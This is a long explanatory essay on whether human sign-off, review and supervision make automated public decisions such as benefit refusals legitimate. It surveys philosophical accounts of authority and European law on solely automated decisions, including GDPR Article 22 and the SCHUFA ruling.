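# How much human oversight automated decisions need to be legitimate

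## What legitimacy means and how people can take part in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about people that software, including artificial intelligence (AI), wholly or mainly determines, such as whether someone gets a welfare payment, a loan, a visa or bail. Human oversight means giving people some part in these decisions. Lawmakers, companies and public agencies often ask a person to approve, review or supervise them, and often say that this makes the decisions legitimate. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it does and what kind of involvement would be enough.

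Suppose a public agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. Software reads each application and proposes to pay or refuse. It gets 5% of the claims wrong, which comes to 5,000 wrong decisions a year. Before each decision takes effect, an official looks at a screen and clicks "approve". The agency is imaginary, but its error rate is not a harsh one. In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, the payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, and states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI tools that flag problem cases. (The SNAP figure counts overpayments and underpayments, so it is only a loose comparison for wrong yes-or-no decisions.)

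If the official approves whatever appears on the screen, the same 5,000 decisions are wrong with or without the official's click. The click might still matter for another reason, and the one people usually give is legitimacy.

### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's moral entitlement to decide for others, which is separate from whether it decides well. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat legitimacy as a relation between those who hold power through a decision system and those subject to its decisions. They define power as the ability to unilaterally settle matters that affect other people's interests, and they ask what could make such power permissible in a society of free and equal people.

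In their best illustration, someone with an excellent investment record has a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. The investor cares about the friend and would manage the friend's money properly and better than the friend does. None of this gives the investor the right to take over the friend's accounts.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks three questions about power: what ends it serves, how its holders exercise it, and who has the right to exercise it. For the benefit agency in the example, the "what" question is whether paying people in need is a proper aim. The "how" question is broader, covering whether the rules are public, whether like cases are treated alike, and whether claimants can see the evidence and answer it. The "who" question is whether someone with the right to do so gave the agency,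 and whoever wrote its software, the power to decide. Lazar (2024) applies the same questions to search engines and social media in *Governing the Algorithmic City*.

Writers use "legitimacy" in different senses. Lazar uses it for good answers to the "how" question and uses "authority" for good answers to the "who" question. Stone and Mittelstadt tie legitimacy to the "who" question, which matches the sense of moral entitlement given above.

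In this sense of legitimacy, accuracy is a question of how decisions are made. Cutting the agency's error rate from 5% to 1% would prevent 4,000 wrong decisions a year, but it would not show whether the agency has the right to decide. Fairness is also a question of how decisions are made. In another of Stone and Mittelstadt's examples, a girl has the right to choose her own birthday dinner even if her choice is a little unfair to her brother. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the question of legitimacy should come before other questions of fairness. Equalizing a facial-analysis program's error rates across racial groups does not answer the objection of people who fear that the authorities will use the program to oppress them.

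Legality is closer to legitimacy, since in a democracy a law is the usual way to give an agency its power. But a government can have laws without being entitled to rule, as apartheid South Africa did. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that its law against murder was still worth enforcing, so a good enough end can justify a particular use of power without making it legitimate. Courts can also disagree about what is legal. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for a poverty-relief grant unconstitutional. The government has appealed and the ruling may be reversed, but whether the vetting is morally legitimate does not depend on which court ruled last.

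Public acceptance is the easiest of these to mistake for legitimacy, because many social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) takes this approach. A clearer name for such belief is perceived legitimacy, and it matters because people cooperate more readily with an authority they recognise. Good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy. Abiri's example is social media platforms, which gave people far more ways to speak and organise. The public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules.

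People can also be wrong to believe that an organization is legitimate. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think the risk is greater with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, software looks objective, and its owners often keep how it works secret.

Some philosophers reject the separation between entitlement and performance, holding that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) cites Holm, who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of algorithmic referral decisions. If Holm is right, the official's click matters only for the errors it prevents. Lazar answers that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign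 dictator, just because he is a dictator.

The example of the friend's money is of limited help in this dispute. The friend is the obvious person to decide about their own money, but no claimant has that standing over a public fund, and somebody has to decide the claims. This makes the question of who should decide more pressing, because several bodies could probably do the job competently, and competence alone does not determine which of them should do it.

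### When software takes over part of the task

The agency presumably had the power to decide claims before it bought any software. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing legitimate power carries over to automated decisions. An employer who may lawfully hire and fire does not need new permission for each new tool. They argue that a new justification is needed when automation creates a new power relation, either because a new party now shares the power or because the power itself has changed.

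Software suppliers are the most obvious new party to an automated decision. Suppose the benefit law refers to a claimant's "regular income" without defining it. A programmer has to choose how many months to average and whether a monthly gift from a relative counts. That choice applies to all 100,000 claimants, whereas an official would decide one claim at a time and a colleague might decide differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe programmers in this position as "effectively usurping the authority to define policy".

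COMPAS, for example, is a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and US judges consult it when they decide on detention before trial. Its supplier, Northpointe, kept its workings secret. Lazar points out that the company's chief executive could affect detention decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. Nobody outside the proper legislative and judicial processes previously had such broad influence over these decisions. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, COMPAS also changed the judges' own power, because they could now base a decision on a score without being able to inspect how it was produced.

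Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, takes the opposing view that calls for more public participation in governing AI answer no real demand for legitimisation and duplicate existing governance structures. As Wielinga and Buijsman report the argument, AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it is always used within an institution that already has the relevant powers. The benefit agency, for example, uses software to refuse claims, but parliament gave it that power and it previously refused claims with paper files. Himmelreich still wants administration and the executive to become more democratic in general, but without special arrangements for AI.

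Stone and Mittelstadt reply that he is looking for the wrong thing, because it is a change in who holds power over whom that needs justification, and this can happen without the agency becoming more coercive. Wielinga and Buijsman add cases in which the existing chain of authority looks weak. Civil servants in Dutch municipalities have developed systems of this kind on their own initiative, without any policy choice by the government. If an elected government had ordered the systems, Wielinga and Buijsman would no longer object that the systems dominate citizens, but they might still object that the systems are oppressive.

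The disagreement seems narrower than the titles suggest. Himmelreich's argument is strong when software applies rules the legislature has already settled, but weak when a supplier decides details the legislature left open. Both sides would also turn to existing legislatures and regulators before creating new bodies.

If new power does need a new justification, three familiar candidates are consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Consent works badly for benefit claims because it must be informed and voluntary, and a claimant who needs the money has no other agency to go to. Public reason, the idea that the powerful must justify themselves on grounds no reasonable person would reject, suits constitutional basics. It is much less help in deciding how many wrongful refusals to tolerate to avoid one wrongful payment, because reasonable people disagree about that. Under democratic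 authorisation, citizens with equal influence decide, usually through representatives, who may hold the power and within what limits. In the journal version of their paper, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) judge it the most promising and widely applicable option, though consent and public reason can still legitimate some systems.

### The forms of human involvement

People can enter the process at several points, and the points differ in who acts, when, on what information and with what power.

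| Form | Who acts | When | On what information | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | A legislature, minister or regulator | Before any case arises | The system's purpose, design and test results | To permit the system, limit it or refuse it |
| Sign-off | An official | In every case, before the decision takes effect | The software's proposal and perhaps the claimant's file | To approve the proposal or reject it |
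| Review on request | Another official or a tribunal | After the decision, if someone affected objects | The file, the decision and whatever the claimant adds | To uphold the decision or replace it |
| System-level supervision | Auditors, managers or a regulator | While the system runs | Samples of cases, error rates, patterns of complaint | To order corrections or suspend the system |
| Withdrawal | The body that authorised the system, or a court | At any time after authorisation | Audit findings, legal challenges, public objections | To end the system's permission to decide |

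Insurance is a familiar example of prior authorisation. Parliaments and regulators set capital requirements and ban discrimination, and insurers then set each premium themselves. Lazar argues that authorisation must be public to work. He imagines a town that uses software to pick 100 special litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of them can show a passer-by that they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

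Sign-off depends a good deal on how much time officials have. The benefit agency has 400 claims a day to approve over 250 working days. One official working eight hours a day would have 72 seconds for each claim, and a team of ten would have 12 minutes. Sign-off without examining the case, or without real power to refuse, is rubber-stamping, and some laws try to rule this out by requiring "meaningful" human involvement. In practice, much of this depends on staffing. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which is responsible for SNAP.

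Review on request lets people supply facts that the software had no place for. One automated assessment for state-funded home care asked whether the applicant had any foot problems. The assessor recorded no problems because the applicant was an amputee. A reviewer who heard from the applicant would see the mistake at once, but only people who object get a review.

Supervisors, by contrast, look across many cases. They may never meet a claimant, but they could notice that most of the 5,000 errors fall on people with irregular earnings, which no official with a single file could see. They can suspend the system while someone repairs it. Withdrawal goes further because it revokes the permission itself. Lazar compares it to withdrawing consent, which makes something that was permissible no longer permissible.

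People who write about AI often summarise these roles with phrases about a loop. A human "in the loop" is usually someone whose approval the system needs, as in sign-off. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene but does not have to, as in some system-level supervision. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning, but writers tend to use it for people who set a system's limits and can end its use, which is closest to prior authorisation and withdrawal. None of the phrases fits review on request, because they describe the operators' position and the claimant is the one who starts a review.

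Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the metaphor of a human "in the loop". It comes from remote-controlled machinery, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. A benefit decision goes out to the claimant with no such return path. The phrase also confuses being informed with being in control. A person kept "in the loop" by a colleague hears the news but normally does nothing about it, and an official could be in the loop in the same way. Wilson and colleagues would instead ask who takes part, where they stand in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

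### What a person might contribute

The most obvious benefit of human oversight is fewer errors. An official might catch some of the 5,000 errors at sign-off, a reviewer might reverse wrongful refusals, and a supervisor who finds one faulty rule might correct thousands of decisions at once. Each would catch different mistakes. Reviewers, for instance, will rarely see wrongful payments, because claimants seldom appeal when they receive money they should not have.

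A person may also be able to answer for the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions: an outside body gets information about what happened, can debate it with those responsible, and can pass judgment with consequences. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), Schmitz and Bryson argue that the consequences depend on there being a human to face them, because people mind losing a promotion, a job or their liberty. They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, for example when the agency blames the software and the supplier blames the agency's instructions. They insist that these sinks result from design choices in the institution and the technology, and that better choices avoid them. Answerability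 is separate from catching errors, because a second program that checked the first might halve the mistakes but still leave claimants with no one to hold responsible.

Lastly, human involvement might connect the decision to the people it governs. Most officials in a democracy are unelected, and Schmitz and Bryson argue that these officials' power is legitimate because lines of responsibility run from them up to elected representatives. Lazar asks for an audit trail that can show, on demand, who made a decision, who authorised them to make it, and so on back to the people as a whole. The official who clicks "approve" could be one link in that trail. But the trail could also run from the software to the minister who approved its use, and from the minister to parliament, without including that official.

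## Whether an accurate automated decision needs a person at all

Suppose the benefit agency runs a trial and finds that officials working without software get 8% of claims wrong, while the software gets 5% wrong. Using the software therefore prevents 3,000 wrong decisions a year. Having an official sign off each claim might add errors. If the official overrode 2,000 of the software's proposals and was right to do so in 800 cases, the overrides would correct 800 errors and replace 1,200 correct decisions with wrong ones. The agency would end the year with 5,400 wrong decisions instead of 5,000.

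How often officials improve on software is an empirical question, but whether there is still a reason to involve a person if they don't is a moral one. The arguments for involving a person support different kinds of involvement. If sound, some show that a person must really decide the case and sign off on it, while others show only that a person must be able to give reasons when a claimant asks, or that an identifiable office must be accountable for the system, even if nobody there ever opens a claimant's file.

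### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's influential account of authority seems to leave the official with nothing to do. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority exists to serve the people under it. Its directives bind people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following the directives than by following their own judgement. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, explains that such a directive replaces people's own weighing of their reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

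Say the agency tells a claimant to repay $400 that it overpaid. The claimant has a reason to repay what they owe and no reason to repay more. If the agency's calculation is more reliable than the claimant's, the claimant does better by paying the $400 than by working out the sum at the kitchen table. It makes no difference here whether an official or a program did the calculation. Applied to software, the argument runs:

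1. A directive binds people if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would.
2. For some decisions, following the software's output would help people at least as much as following an official's.
3. So for those decisions the software's output has at least as good a claim to bind people, and an official's approval adds nothing.

Raz was not discussing software, and he later accepted that being right is not enough to give someone authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall had raised the example of a financial expert who knows exactly how you should save for retirement. You might do best by obeying the expert in everything, but the expert still has no authority over you. According to Peter, Raz replied that expertise supports authority only when combined with other considerations, such as a need for people to coordinate or for someone to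 fix a vague boundary.

The benefit agency seems to meet that condition, because somebody has to decide whether a monthly gift counts as income, and everyone needs the same answer. This is a reason to have one authority for the whole scheme, but it doesn't show that an official should look at each claim.

The premise that automated decisions are accurate has to mean more than that they happen to turn out right. Peter imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and yells random instructions that happen to get everybody off the plane. Peter thinks the attendant lacks legitimate authority, which requires being able to identify the right reasons, or at least being ready to defer to someone who can. An agency that installed untested software and got lucky would be in the attendant's position, unlike one that had tested the software properly and deferred to it because of the results.

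Testing also needs a standard for what counts as a correct decision. Arithmetic mistakes are easy to count, but someone has to settle whether an agency was right to treat two friends sharing a flat as a couple before anyone can call the software 95% accurate. Peter argues that expertise can ground political authority, but that political questions are often so complex that anyone's claim to expertise will be contested. In those cases, she thinks the justification has to come from people's accountability to one another.

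Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* (2003), argues that Raz's test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The most common moderate criticism, according to the journal's summary of Raz's article, is that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Neither criticism clearly requires a clerk to take part in the decision, since the bond would be with the government, not the clerk. Even on Raz's view, though, the agency needs a responsible office that chose the standard, tested the software against it and can explain why people should rely on the result.

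### Freedom from an official's whim

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) goes further and argues that removing the official can be a gain in itself, whatever happens to the error rate. The argument relies on the neo-republican idea that freedom means living without domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may never interfere, but whose choices still depend on the master staying kind. Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of this view, tests for freedom by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

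A claimant whose rent depends on how an official reads "regular income" has a reason to try to please that official. Laws reduce this dependence, but the officials who apply them still use their own judgement wherever the law is vague. Pettit thinks this discretion is harmless if people can contest the decision, abuse is punishable, and the official is trustworthy by local standards. Citizens must also have equal influence over the law, and the law must rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

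Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions suffice. Their example is police power to search people on "reasonable suspicion". Citizens might adopt that standard democratically and be able to complain about each search, but it is vague, and the authorities will often defer to the officer's reading of it. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone searched this way will agree that the officer had them at his mercy. Software, by contrast, has no will, so on Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone. It also has no moods, so it treats rude claimants the same as polite ones.

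One objection is that software does what its owners want. If a bank writes a program to decide on loans, its customers are still subject to the bankers' will. Sparks and Jayaram agree about the bank, but they point out that even a self-serving rule, once it is public and fixed, lets people know what to expect and plan around it, whereas an official's favour can change from one appointment to the next. A public system can also be better than the bank's, because elected representatives or their appointees can adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and designers can restrict it to factors that everyone can accept.

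This reply works best for software that applies stable, published rules. It is weaker for a model that a supplier can retrain overnight, because whoever controls the retraining has at least as much arbitrary power as the old officials, and has it over all 100,000 claimants at once. So if the aim is to end domination, the agency needs controls on who may change the system, when and with whose permission, or it will only have moved the discretion to where claimants can't see it.

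Some neo-republicans also deny that domination needs a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke describes a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but the authorities would effectively punish him only if he attacked a man. Gädeke thinks only the women are dominated, and that the source of their domination is the social order that gives them a lower standing. If she is right, removing the official's will from a decision does little for people whom the rules themselves treat as inferior.

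Automation also has a political drawback. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), Livermore argues that a liberal state depends on officials being able to disagree and resist from the inside. The American constitution was written on the assumption that people would run its institutions and get in the way of anyone concentrating power. Sparks and Jayaram count the discretion that lets officials humiliate claimants as a reason to automate, but the same discretion lets officials refuse unlawful orders, and it's hard to remove one without losing the other. Still, a government could keep this kind of resistance by staffing the offices that run and check the software with people who can refuse orders, without having them approve each claim.

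Sparks and Jayaram expect that most people would feel uneasy about a machine sentencing them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. One explanation is that a judge, unlike a machine, could have been in the defendant's place. They find this insufficient, because nobody would call a society democratic if it picked lifelong rulers at random in childhood, even though anyone might have been picked.

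They prefer the explanation that citizens and officials should be able to judge each other. An official judges the claimant, and the claimant can blame or resent the official, who will feel it. People can criticise a program, but blaming it is pointless, and its designer can often say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the result.

Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, because "Society, after all, isn't like a marriage." If it does matter, rubber-stamping is not enough. An official who approves everything can be blamed but has done little to deserve it, like the low-level bureaucrat in their discussion who was only following rules. Claimants would need either an official with real discretion, which brings back the domination that automation was meant to remove, or a responsible office close enough to the decisions that its head can't plead ignorance. The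 second seems better because it doesn't make every claimant depend on one person's mood again.

### Why knowing better may not be enough

Raz's argument relies heavily on knowledge to justify authority. The philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer authority from knowledge, and he calls this the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than the patient, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

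Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a Nazi's objection has no weight, but many mistaken views do qualify. For example, if those who know the truth should rule, then followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everybody else. People of other faiths could reasonably doubt that these rulers know the truth, and Estlund thinks their doubt blocks the claim to power even if the rulers are right.

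The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that, as an answer to what makes someone boss, "because I know best" sounds more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He also wrote that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund had already granted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too and that the question of what makes someone boss can sometimes have a good answer.

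Caplan has a point about the test, since a lot depends on who counts as qualified. But even if Estlund is right, his argument only counts against software whose authority is supposed to come from its superior judgment. The benefit agency's software can instead get its authority from parliament, which chose to use it. Estlund's own model of a legitimate procedure is the jury trial. A proper verdict binds people within limits even when it is wrong, because the procedure tends to get things right and people can accept it. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody thinks it could justify sending someone to prison. An agency could defend a mistaken refusal in the same way as a mistaken verdict if parliament had authorised the system and its reliability was public knowledge. This defence requires prior authorisation and a responsible office, but it does not require a person to sign off each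 decision.

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), builds on Estlund to reach a more worrying conclusion. "Algocracy" is his word for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and limit how people can take part. He sets aside the familiar worry that governments collect data secretly and concentrates on opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how the system reaches its results. His argument is short:

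1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books, but under "chaotic storage" an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode. Workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything until the algorithm plots a route for them. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make public administration depend on algorithms in the same way.

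Danaher argues that if the state is going to coerce people as moral equals, they must be able to examine the factors that drive its decisions. They don't need every detail of the code, he says, but knowing roughly what a system is for, as the warehouse workers do, is not enough. He accepts that designers could in principle build systems that people can examine, but he expects trade secrets, machine learning and the tangle of programs built on other programs to make this difficult in practice.

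Danaher argues that human review would not solve this problem on its own. If the system is beyond human understanding, the reviewer can't understand it either. If experts can understand it, citizens and courts will have to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithm with the rule by experts that Estlund objected to. The official who reviews claims understands the model's workings no better than the claimant does. Danaher's argument supports giving reasons on request, in a form that ordinary people can use, and preferring software that makes such reasons possible.

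Danaher's first premise looks too strong. Claimants never took much part in officials' decisions about their claims, and few could have explained how the ministry set its rates. Danaher grants that people already defer to experts routinely, and answers that we should overcome this if we can. But he also holds that legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures. On that view, a very accurate but somewhat opaque system could be more legitimate overall than the erratic officials it replaced. Opacity would then be a drawback to weigh, more serious in some systems than in others. For example, a program that adds up a claimant's income and compares it with a published limit is barely opaque.

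Volkov makes a different objection in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025). He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because opaque government violates its obligations to the public and the public's rights. An official who hides the grounds for a refusal wrongs the claimant by breaching a duty to explain. Software doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards that condemn a secretive official may apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule would be legitimate.

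That may be right about an imagined state in which algorithms govern and nobody is responsible for them, but it does much less to excuse the benefit agency. The agency owed claimants an explanation before it bought the software, and it can't escape that duty by giving the work to something that has no duties. Volkov's objection suggests that critics of opacity should criticize the institution that chose a system it can't explain.

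### Decisions in the public's name

Another group of arguments starts from what makes a decision public. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that some decisions get their value partly from who makes them. An institution makes a public decision in the name of all citizens, and to count as public the decision must be transparent and open to public discussion, participation and challenge. AI often fails these conditions, and they think the failure is structural, so better engineering would not remove it. Extensive use of AI therefore distances citizens from decisions and undermines their claim that the state's actions are their own.

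The argument needs some limit, because people readily accept being stopped in the public's name by a traffic light with no police officer beside it. Presumably they accept this because the public has already settled everything that matters about red lights, so no judgement is needed when the light changes. Much of benefit administration is closer to the traffic light than to a trial. For the rest, it isn't clear that an official's approval would help. If a model refuses a claim for reasons nobody can discuss, an official's approval doesn't make those reasons any easier to discuss. Publishing the rules, explaining decisions and letting people challenge them would better meet Dorfman and Harel's conditions.

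Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives officials a larger role. She sees a public administration as a "community of practice", a group of people who learn a job together and know more about it than they could write down. Officials keep track of what a divided public wants by arguing with one another and with elected representatives, and this gives unelected staff some democratic legitimacy. Frost argues that machine learning doesn't fit into these exchanges, and that the loss would remain even if engineers removed all bias and opacity.

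If a change in the housing market led many claimants to move in with relatives, officials who handle claims would talk about it at lunch, notice that the income rule now produces silly results, and raise it with the ministry. A model trained on last year's claims would keep applying last year's patterns. If Frost has this kind of knowledge in mind, losing it matters, though an understaffed benefits office may have little of it. Sign-off would be a poor way to preserve it, because officials clicking through separate queues barely form a community. Her argument supports having an office whose staff see enough cases, and have enough time and influence, to question what the system is doing.

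Another version of the argument is that a decision needs the right reasons as well as the right outcome. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin has done wrong even if the defendant is guilty. The public's representatives made the law for certain purposes, and a decision under that law should rest on reasons that connect the facts of the case to those purposes. People must also have access to those reasons. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens have an interest in the state treating them as equals and a further interest in seeing that it does, because they disagree about justice and know that everyone, officials included, is biased towards their own side. A claimant who hears only that the software is right 95% of the time can't tell whether the refusal served the law's purpose or was one of the 5,000 mistakes.

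Human decisions don't always come with reasons either. A police officer who recognises a suspect can say little more than "I recognise him", and people accept this. So when a camera identifies a speeding driver, people don't lose an explanation they used to get. The objection applies where software replaces a step that officials used to explain, as with a refusal letter that once gave grounds. In those cases, the argument requires that people can get reasons on request. Either a person or software can make the first decision, as long as the reasons given are the ones that produced the result and weren't made up afterwards.

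Not every explanation helps, however. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines a popular kind that tells people what they would have to change to get a different result. A migrant refused a residence permit might learn that they need more money in the bank. This is useful, but it also gives the state new power over them. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to move house or seek mental health treatment if they want their child back. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to check whether the advice made sense. She would rather governments justify the whole system to the public in terms people can argue about, including who gains from it and who bears the burdens.

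Pamuk's proposal seems right for disputes about policy, but it can't fully replace giving reasons for individual decisions. A good public defence of the system doesn't help a claimant who thinks the agency has confused them with someone of the same name.

### Individual judgement and the non-delegable core

The most direct argument for human sign-off is that each person is owed a judgement on their own case. Under this principle, which Reuben Binns calls individual justice, a decision-maker should assess each case on its merits instead of generalising from other cases. For example, the police may fine a driver they measured speeding, but they may not fine someone for owning a sports car, however strongly ownership correlates with speeding. *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, from the American Society of Comparative Law, argues that legal decisions call for an individual assessment, not a forecast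 from a larger set of cases. Machine learning typically produces such a forecast, because it classifies people by their similarity to others.

The usual reply, that officials generalise too, weakens the argument from individual justice. An experienced official who finds a claim suspicious is comparing it with earlier claims, probably with less data and more prejudice than the software. But using statistics to decide which claims to investigate is still different from using them to decide what someone gets. If software flags a claim because it resembles past frauds, the decision can rest on what the claimant did as long as an investigator checks the claimant's bank statements, rather than the payment being stopped because of the resemblance alone. Software that applies an income limit to a claimant's own income makes no prediction. Individual justice therefore requires a person, or at least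 a proper inquiry, for decisions that would otherwise rest on prediction.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts the case for a general right to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. His argument is strongest when these two rights conflict. A claimant whom a tired official wrongly refuses has received an individual judgement, but might well have preferred the software's decision. In the example at the start of this section, the officials who signed off decisions corrected 800 errors and introduced 1,200. Anyone who defends sign-off on grounds of individual justice has to be willing to tell the people affected by those 1,200 errors that an official's attention was worth it.

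*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that one class of decisions needs a person however good automated decisions become, because a machine cannot bear responsibility. This class is the "non-delegable core", an idea that Zeynep Engin and David Hand introduced in 2025. It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The paper holds that a human must be present in the act of making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or checking outputs afterwards is not enough. Its argument does not depend on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's claim, made in the 1970s, that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom.

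They also think that better software makes the problem worse. The more often a system is right, the harder it is to second-guess, and an official who always defers to it has in effect delegated the decision. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on benefits. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt is a strong example of lost responsibility, but because it was badly wrong, it is a poor test of what an accurate system needs.

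The strongest objection Engin and colleagues consider, which is close to Huq's, is that well-designed software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this but reply that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it. Having a second AI check the first doesn't change that either, since it only adds another step before the chain of responsibility reaches a person.

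Engin and colleagues are right that the chain of accountability has to end with a person, but that person could be the minister. Ministers have long answered for thousands of decisions they never saw, and Engin and colleagues themselves describe a chain that runs from civil servant to minister to parliament to voters. They need a further premise to show that a human must make the decision as well as answer for it, and they supply one when they discuss the objection that people wrote the rules the software follows. They say that writing the rules isn't enough when the rules did not anticipate the case.

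This is a good reason to want a person in unanticipated cases, but it doesn't apply to everything on their list. A benefit refusal can threaten someone's subsistence, and so perhaps a fundamental right, even when it depends only on whether their income was above a published limit. That leaves no judgement to make, so a responsible office and reasons on request would seem to be enough. Taking a child into care does require judgement, because no rule written beforehand could settle how to weigh this parent's illness against this child's attachment to them. The person who answers for that decision should therefore be someone who made it.

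An agency that accepted this distinction would have to sort unusual claims from routine ones. Software could sort them only by what the form has room for, and it would have classed the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems as routine. Often only the claimant knows that the case is unusual, so the sorting can't depend on the agency alone.

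## What the law counts as a human decision

European data protection law separates decisions that software makes alone from decisions that a person makes with software's help. Lawmakers have mostly not tried to sort unusual claims from routine ones. When software alone refuses a claim, the claimant gets special protections, such as a right to have a person look at the case. Most of these protections don't apply when an official refuses the claim with software's help, presumably because a person has already looked at it. The claimant's protections therefore depend largely on whether an official who clicks "approve" on the software's recommendation counts as having made the decision.

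### When a decision is "solely" automated

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit claim clearly has such effects, while choosing which shoe advert to show someone usually doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

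*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sets out three exceptions to the ban. An organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The benefit agency would probably need a law, because it has no contract with claimants and their consent would hardly be voluntary. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. A law that permits automation must contain suitable safeguards.

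Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by hiring someone to press a button. Under joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". Both phrases are quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

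In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. On that view, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had decided nothing, or get one from the bank, which couldn't explain the score.

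The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. So judges may treat the software's output as the decision even when a person makes the final choice.

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company supplies to another, and the Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow the score for the ruling to apply. Its reasoning could also apply to the benefit agency, whose officials act on a result they didn't produce. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence on its own that officials aren't making the decisions themselves. The agency's software is right about 95% of claims, so a perfect official would approve 380 of the day's 400 proposals and reject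 20. If the officials together reject only one a day, they have let at least 19 mistakes through, which should make a court suspicious. Evidence of whether they looked at anything besides the proposal would be more useful.

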